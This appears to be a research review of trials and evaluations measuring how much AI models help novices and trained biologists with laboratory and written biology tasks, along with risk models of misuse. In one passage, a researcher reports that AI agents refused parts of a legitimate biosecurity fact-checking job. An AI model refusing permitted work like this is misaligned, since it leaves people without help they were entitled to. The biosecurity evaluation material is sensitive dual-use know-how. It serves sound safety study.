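Romero-Severson and colleagues list, in order of importance, what makes a good substitute for a dangerous task. It should be safe even when people make mistakes, and hard enough that few people succeed without AI. It should resemble the work a realistic attacker would do. People who fail one part should still be able to try the next, so that researchers can see which parts are hard. Success should depend on a measurement rather than an observer's opinion.

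Active Site set five tasks. Three formed a core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring an amount of RNA. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

This separation also made the work easier than a real project, in which a mistake at one stage can ruin the next. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with all the necessary materials. But the staff gave them a goal without a procedure, which made the trial harder than most laboratory classes. Participants had to work out what to do, what the equipment was for and which items to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether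 a beginner could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

The trial ran for eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked but were not allowed to study at home. The length of a trial affects the measured uplift as well as the success rates. For example, half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, but the internet group took until day 45 to reach half.

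Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so only the people who assess their work can be blind to the groups. Active Site had two couriers collect coded samples and mix those from both groups before passing them on. This precaution mattered because the staff changed some of the criteria during the study. After the sessions had ended, they cut the amount of product that counted as success on the virus task to a fifth of the original target, which limited supplies had made unrealistic. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one.

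### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot shows why a small trial can reveal a lot about how people use AI but little about uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each person had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria.

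On the first attempt, three people with AI finished, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three and two of them, respectively. Staff had also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so some of the control group may have succeeded because of a human expert.

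The researchers learned more from their observations than from the scores. They expected beginners to prefer a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but in early tests people found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for a rich description of how people use AI, rather than for statistical significance. They suggest finding the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then building cheaper tests of those points to run on each new model. This is sensible advice for designing tests, but somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it raises beginners' chances of success by a tenth or by a factor of five, which cannot be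 determined from a description of ten people.

### What Active Site found

The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The table compares the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial with the actual rates.

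| Task | Internet only, assumed | With AI, assumed | Internet only, actual | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Measuring small volumes | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | – | – | 7% | 10% |

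The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because comparing only those who stayed can undo the benefit of random assignment, although 64 people stayed in each group. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would still be up to a 19 per cent chance that at least one would show an apparently significant benefit.

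The cell result also bears on the older argument about tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. So even without AI, a person with eight weeks and an equipped laboratory needed only about a beginner's skill to have an even chance at this task. An even chance at the whole core sequence required far more skill, with or without AI.

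Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far they got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step, and the exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary divides the work differently and gives 16 steps out of 17.) The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so one early advantage can be counted several times. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

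Another model combined the success rates for all five tasks. It estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference or done slight harm, and it probably did not triple a beginner's chances. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The model also assumes that AI has somewhat similar effects on different tasks. If AI explains cell care well but plans DNA work badly, as the participants' conversations with it suggest, the estimate for a "typical" task may not mean very much.

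People with AI sent it about 23 messages a day, but those who used it most were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph might have been the easiest way to ask about a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense because manual technique is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

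### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, which required about 75 people in each group if the success rates were 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. They recruited as planned, but the table shows that the success rates they had assumed were roughly right only for growing cells without AI and far too high for the other two core tasks.

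A short calculation shows what the trial could detect in practice. Suppose that AI really raised the rate for the core sequence from 6.6 to 20 per cent. With 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, the measured difference would vary by chance with a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points:

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77) ≈ 0.054

The trial used a one-sided test for a benefit at the 5 per cent level. On a normal approximation, a difference is significant on this test if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. For the measured difference to exceed that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.49 in all. With a standard error of 5.4 points, that is 13.4 points, so the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about threefold or more, from 6.6 per cent to at least 20 per cent.

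Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly a doubling of the success rate. By the same approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Once a study has results, its confidence interval is more useful than its statistical power. The 95 per cent interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. This is fairly good evidence that these models did not triple beginners' chances in these conditions, but it does not rule out a doubling.

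The low rates also reveal a problem with Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose a task that hardly anybody can do without AI. Such a task works very well if AI lets many people succeed, but if AI helps only a little, almost everyone in both groups fails and the researchers learn little. They cannot know in advance how much AI will help, so it is safer to include some moderately difficult tasks, as Active Site did with growing cells.

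Averages can also hide differences between beginners that matter for misuse. Nine people altogether completed the whole sequence, whereas only about two in each group would have done so if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus. Part of the reason is that people who dropped out counted as failing everything, but the result also suggests that a few beginners were much more capable than the rest. The trial was too small to show whether AI helps such people more or less than average.

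### Bad advice can look like clumsy hands

Some readers took Active Site's result as confirmation that tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing complex biology. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were simply not good enough. To find out more, researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with AI. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

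The DNA task begins with a planning stage that people can do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, and 12 people eventually succeeded at the task. On those figures, only about one in five people with a good plan could carry it out, which makes manual skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several extra items along with the right ones, and then used the wrong combination. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, so Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the success rate for the hands-on part could have been that high. In the conversations, the models had also often given wrong advice.

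This makes the trial's result weaker evidence that manual skill is a barrier. An experiment fails whether someone carries out a bad plan perfectly or spoils a good one, so the final result alone is not enough to tell which happened. The difference matters because manual skill improves with practice, whereas a better model could remove planning mistakes for everybody at once.

The 29 people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful at the bench, so beginners in general might succeed less often than their 41 per cent, even with perfect advice. If the other 31 people who requested materials had succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32 per cent. That would have been well above the internet group's 18 per cent, but it is closer to a best case than a prediction.

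The counts also cover only the AI group. People with only the internet may have made as many planning mistakes or more, and without a count for them, nobody can tell how much uplift the bad advice concealed. Some bad plans may also have come from the participants rather than a model, since people can misunderstand good advice or fail to ask for it.

Only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at producing the harmless virus. Even if all of them had also assembled the DNA correctly, no more than 18 per cent of the group could have completed the core sequence, unless the time they saved had helped more people produce the virus. Lack of manual skill, lack of time or bad advice on the other tasks would still have stopped most people. The reanalysis therefore shows that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier, but it may still have been an important one.

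### How long a result stays current

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements matter most for beginners, who ask vague questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong. These improvements are a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, at least in planning. But the finding is about the models' answers, and it is unknown how many more beginners would succeed at the bench with those answers.

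The trial's estimate of uplift applies to models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 it was probably too low for the best ones. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters still expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. The internet group's results should last longer, because people without AI have much the same videos and textbooks as before. These results are the best public baseline for what an untrained person can do alone in a well-equipped laboratory.

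No public trial seems to have tested beginners at the bench with 2026 models. Some newer work tests the models alone, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, does with 100 tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported results that sound more worrying than Active Site's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. The finding appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

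The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, and five completed the core sequence without AI, so successes alone do not show how much AI helped. AISI did compare people with and without AI on written plans, and found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to produce a feasible one. Active Site's results show that much can still go wrong when people try to carry out a plan.

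Bench trials take too long to repeat for every new model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, which took eight weeks at the bench and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four leading models came out while it was running. Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model are accurate.

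This would work only where a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than the quick tests predicted, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs. It cannot do that after releasing the model's trained parameters, known as open weights, because anyone can then run and alter the model. Even for models that a company controls, a six-month gap could leave the risk too high for too long. METR's article suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants and gives them each new model as it appears.

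Experienced staff are harder to find for these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as developing some written biology tests, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. The METR researcher also thinks trials could underestimate what people can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn to use AI well and other people may later build better tools around the same model. Since safeguards take months to develop, the researcher argues that companies should build them before a trial shows they are needed.

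Both bench trials tested only beginners. AI might help trained biologists more, or it might add little to what they already know. Giving them the same tasks would not settle this, because many would succeed without AI. A trial would need harder tasks, which would require more safety precautions and have a less obvious standard of success. It would also have to recruit trained biologists, who are much more expensive and harder to find than students.

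## Testing AI assistance on written and computer tasks

Trained biologists are much easier to recruit for a day or two at a desk than for eight weeks in a laboratory, so almost all the evidence on how AI affects them comes from studies done outside the laboratory. Participants answer questions, write plans or do computer work, and graders score the results. These studies are fairly quick and cheap, and they can cover topics too dangerous for a laboratory trial. But nobody carries out the plans, so the scores don't measure manual skill or the ability to recover when an experiment fails.

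### Two early studies found little

The first two large studies appeared in January 2024. For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker. The 36 participants, who included experts, students and novices, planned an attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were ordinary public ones, which sometimes refused to help.

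OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the model to half of each group. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

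### A larger effect on novices in 2026

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and tested two groups of them on eight sets of tasks.

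Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks. Each typically did one task, either with AI or without it. The AI users could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The time limit was an hour and a half for most written questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

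The headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But accuracy, after statistical adjustment, rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is closer to 3.4 times. The figures differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18 per cent:

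0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 0.18

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of two success rates only when both rates are low. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to 81 per cent, which is only 1.6 times as high. The Active Site trial's estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so it is comparable with this study's 3.4 rather than its 4.16. From a starting accuracy of 5 per cent, the confidence interval for the odds ratio implies a final accuracy of about 12 to 27 per cent.

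The effect also varied a great deal between tasks, as these average scores show.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| The programming task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| The 13-hour virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On the 13-hour task, the two groups did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, a good part of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping people find the right information, and AI would be less useful to someone who already has a good source. The evidence for this is thin, though, because only about 15 people attempted the task.

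The written results have a similar weakness, because ten people supplied all the answers to the 206 questions, and another ten might have done noticeably better or worse. Each person worked both with and without AI, which reduces this problem because a clever participant raises both scores. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

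### Are the scores too low to matter?

An accuracy of 17 per cent still means most answers were wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter essay drafted with AI assistance, objects that the large multiplier hides how low "absolute competence" remained.

The arithmetic in the objection is correct, but it doesn't account for how hard the tests were. Several sets asked people to pick out every true statement from a list of between four and ten, and an answer with one mistake earned no marks for the question. Random guessing on a list of five would give a completely correct answer one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. Novices with only the internet therefore did little better than guessing on the virology test, and even experts scored 22.2 per cent. The novices with AI beat the experts on that test and on two of the three other sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The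 experts did better on the third, molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3.

But the comparison with experts favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and worked without AI. The study is good evidence that a novice with AI and plenty of time can answer these questions better than an expert in a hurry. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the novice has an expert's skill.

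A better reason for doubt is that novices could not tell which of their answers were right. When people with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for those without it. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test might waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

*Novice Uplift?* also argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to reveal much about weapons. This is a strong objection to the study's claim that safeguards hardly hindered anyone. The study based that claim on the 89.6 per cent of AI users who gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, which is unsurprising if most of their questions gave the models no reason to refuse. The objection is weaker against the uplift result, because someone who lacks basic laboratory knowledge would lack it for a harmful project too.

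### Novices often did worse than the AI alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions directly to the models. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with AI help scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as reading figures, AI alone scored 60.5 per cent and the assisted novices 42.2 per cent. Many novices would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answers unchanged.

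The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. About 83 per cent tried to check the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Checking helps people who can recognise a mistake, but a novice who can't may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Some of the gap arose because novices also used weaker models and could not know in advance which model would score best.

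The novices did beat the models on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8 per cent against the best model's 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI can work well together on open-ended questions. However, the questions were available online, and a few participants found some of them, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to that set early. The novices may have scored higher partly because they searched well online.

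Novices using AI do worse on written tasks than the AI alone, so uplift could grow without any new model as people learn when to trust the ones they have.

### What developers found with trained biologists

Developers publish much of their evidence on experts in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They use these tests when deciding how to release the model. Earlier trials of this kind often had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. In a trial for the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone.

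The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers 33 biologists with doctorates. Average scores were 64 per cent with AI and 37 per cent with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, but no participant produced a complete plan. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan made with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. The higher number for Opus 4.6 than for the older Opus 4.5 suggests that differences of about one failure could be due to chance or to who took part.

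The average number of errors per plan can also be a misleading guide to how often plans succeed. If a single critical failure ruins a plan and such failures occur independently, an average of 6.6 per plan would leave about one plan in 700 with none. An average of 4.3 would leave about one in 74, and a further drop of the same size, to 2.0, would leave about one in 7. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a careful planner avoids several at once. Still, a model could improve steadily for years while nearly all its plans failed, and then another improvement of the same size could produce many plans that work.

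In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for helping with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In September, Anthropic asked specialists to work with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards and to rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave a median of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 thought the new model was no better. Of three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends a lot on who they are and how they use the model.

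Anthropic also paired each of five biologists with an expert in using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a solution to a defensive research problem. Two of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

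That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how a team without it would have done, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Five teams are also too few to show how much of a specialist's advantage remains. But the exercise is some evidence that a trained biologist with AI can get close to a specialist's standard in a neighbouring field, at least in written work.

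Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses. In November, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

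Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two more 16-hour planning exercises, each with 16 participants. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently produced a lot of work quickly, but the work was not good enough to carry out. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

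Mowshowitz accepts that the improvement over earlier models was modest but doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable because the estimate of 15 days is a grader's opinion and Anthropic has not specified what score would count as too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes several tests of the model itself rather than of people using it. Turner (2026) quotes some of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it ran a long series of harmless laboratory tasks in a simulated, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result on the simulation would indicate worrying uplift.

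In a third test, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether short, open-ended questions to a version of the model without safeguards would produce new ideas for threats. The experts were imitating the early steps of someone without specialised knowledge, and they concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This is fairly reassuring about new ideas, since an expert is more likely than a beginner to recognise a good one. But the test did not measure how much the model helps people with things that are already known, and it cannot show what a persistent expert could get from the model, because only two people took part and their questions were deliberately simple.

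### Who gains more, novices or trained people?

No published study gives a good answer to whether AI helps novices or experts more. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study worked without AI, and AI developers' recent trials mostly tested trained people. OpenAI's 2024 study tested AI assistance with both groups. Experts appeared to gain more, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish which group benefited more.

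Whether AI helps novices or experts more also depends on how an analyst measures the gain. Suppose that AI raised novices' scores on a test from 5 to 17 per cent and experts' scores from 22 to 40 per cent (the 40 per cent is invented). Novices would have multiplied their score by 3.4 and experts by only 1.8, but experts would have gained 18 percentage points and novices only 12.

Misuse depends more on who ends up with a reasonable chance of success, and trained people start much closer to that point. They also seem to get more out of AI. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to offer overoptimistic plans and correct them only when somebody objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic's scientific staff also tested the model and found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions. SecureBio's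 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly describes "meaningful expert uplift" from an OpenAI model, with human input still necessary.

AI therefore probably gives novices a larger proportional gain than trained people on written questions, but trained people probably still get further with it on a whole plan. Confidence that trained people get further is only moderate, because the judgement rests mainly on experts' impressions, and it would fall if newer models began to catch their own mistakes. Researchers have done very little testing of people between the two groups, such as recent biology graduates, who are numerous and may matter most.

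### Why a benchmark score is not a skill threshold

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, so they provide the most recent figures. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. The model scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other biology benchmarks, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

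These numbers measure the model's performance without a user, whereas a skill threshold concerns a person's chance of success at a task. They therefore don't show that anyone with the model is now nearly three times as good as a virologist. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study show how much can get lost between a model's answer and its user's. The test also presents each problem clearly in writing, whereas somebody at a bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to ask.

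The questions also do not represent the steps of any one project. A model could answer nine in ten correctly but be wrong about something essential to the user, or it could fail half of them on points that never come up in practice. Doubling a benchmark score therefore does not necessarily double a user's chance of success. The Active Site trial, which used models from about the same period as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, found no significant improvement in completing its core laboratory tasks.

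The published score may also differ from what an ordinary user gets. SecureBio excludes questions that the model refused to answer, so its scores don't reflect the effect of safeguards. Turner, who worked in biodefence for years, ran into safeguards when he used a team of AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried refused some of the work, and he eventually did the checking himself. The review, described in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), is mainly about how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

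Benchmarks are still useful as a warning. If a new model scores about the same as an old one on a wide range of them, an expensive human trial is less urgent, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to run one. To estimate skill from a score, researchers would have to give the same tasks to novices, graduates and specialists, both without AI and with several models of different ability, and measure how each group's success rate changed as the models' scores rose. They would then need to repeat some of that work in a laboratory.

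## Turning a trial result into an estimate of risk

A trial might show that AI doubles beginners' success rate at some task. How much this adds to the risk depends on how many beginners there are, how many of them would ever try to cause harm, and how much of the risk comes from people with more training. Analysts multiply these numbers for each group of people and then add the results.

### The calculation

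The analyst first divides people into groups with similar skill. Multiplying the size of a group by the chance that a member attempts the harm in a given year gives the expected number of attempts. Multiplying that by the chance that an attempt succeeds gives the group's expected successes:

successes a year = people × yearly chance of trying × chance of success

The table does this for an unspecified harm. All of its inputs are invented.

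| Group | People | Yearly chance of trying | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 20% | 0.0002 |
| Trained people | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2% | 0.002 |
| Novices | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 10.1 | | 0.0032 |

A total of 0.0032 successes a year means one about every 310 years on average, or roughly a 3 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Novices make 99 per cent of the attempts but account for only 31 per cent of the successes, compared with 62 per cent for trained people, who make 1 per cent of the attempts.

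To find out what an AI model adds, the analyst repeats the calculation using the success rates people would have with the model, then subtracts the original total. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a version in which the chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying. This version also multiplies by the damage each success would do. The paper uses "uplift" to mean the resulting difference in expected damage, not an improvement in performance.

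An estimate of the risk from computer crime must also include how often each attacker strikes, because one person can attack many targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore estimates the number of attackers and the frequency of their attacks separately. An AI tool that only made attacks faster would raise the frequency without changing the chance of success.

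### Which input matters most

Doubling a group's size, its chance of trying or its chance of success has the same effect on the total, because the three are multiplied together. The size of that effect depends on the group.

| Change to the invented example | Successes added a year | New total, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' success doubles to 40% | 0.0002 | 1.06 |
| Trained people's success doubles to 4% | 0.002 | 1.6 |
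| Novices' success doubles to 0.02% | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| Novices' success triples to 0.03% | 0.002 | 1.6 |
| Everyone becomes twice as likely to try | 0.0032 | 2 |
| Novices' success rises by one percentage point to 1.01% | 0.1 | 32 |

Tripling novices' success rate adds exactly as much as doubling trained people's. In the last row, an increase of only one percentage point is a hundredfold increase for these novices, so it matters whether a trial reports its result as a multiple or in percentage points.

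A trial of ordinary size could not detect that increase. If 150 novices attempted the task and all failed, their true success rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, novices alone would succeed once every five years. The trial result is therefore compatible with either a negligible or an alarming risk. Researchers can get more information from an easier task, but they must then judge how success at that task relates to success at the real one.

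The chance of trying is usually even harder to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, describes one kind of crime for which public records imply about one American case every three years. Some specialists felt strongly that there were more than ten a year. If the chance of trying in the worked example were too low by the same factor of 30, its total would rise from one success in about three centuries to one in about ten years. Trials of AI assistance cannot reduce this uncertainty, because they do not measure how many people want to cause harm.

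### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The success rates in the worked example are assumed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) derives such rates from a chain of steps between wanting to cause biological harm and causing it. An actor has to pass every step. The chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors nearly always fail, very strong ones nearly always pass, and extra power matters most in between. Actors' power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

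In the model, a strong actor would probably be responsible for any event that did happen, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that one strong actor has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, that 1,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance at each step, and that everybody tries once.

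| Steps | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The strong actor is three times as likely to pass each step, and this advantage compounds until, after seven steps, it outweighs the weak actors' greater numbers. Cutting the chain from ten steps to five would multiply the strong actor's chance of success by only 1.7, but would multiply the weak actors' successes by about 400. This is a reason to worry most about products and services that remove whole steps, as dynamite and exploit kits did.

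The crossover point depends on how many weak actors there are. With a million of them instead of 1,000, they would remain the more likely source up to twelve steps. The model's answer also concerns who would be responsible for an event, not how likely the event is.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for the worst biological harms, one step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, and that neither AI nor better biotechnology makes it easier. If so, only well-resourced actors pose a serious risk of these harms, and helping novices with the other steps would barely change that risk. Montague bases the figure on reasoning about how living things behave outside the laboratory, not on measured success rates. The argument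 does not cover smaller harms.

### An estimate for real populations

Righetti applies the calculation to epidemics that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. The model divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. It multiplies each group's size by a member's chances of succeeding in a laboratory, succeeding outside one, and trying in a given year, and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

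Without new AI help, the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year. Righetti then supposes trials find that AI enables another 10 in every 100 science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them write plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

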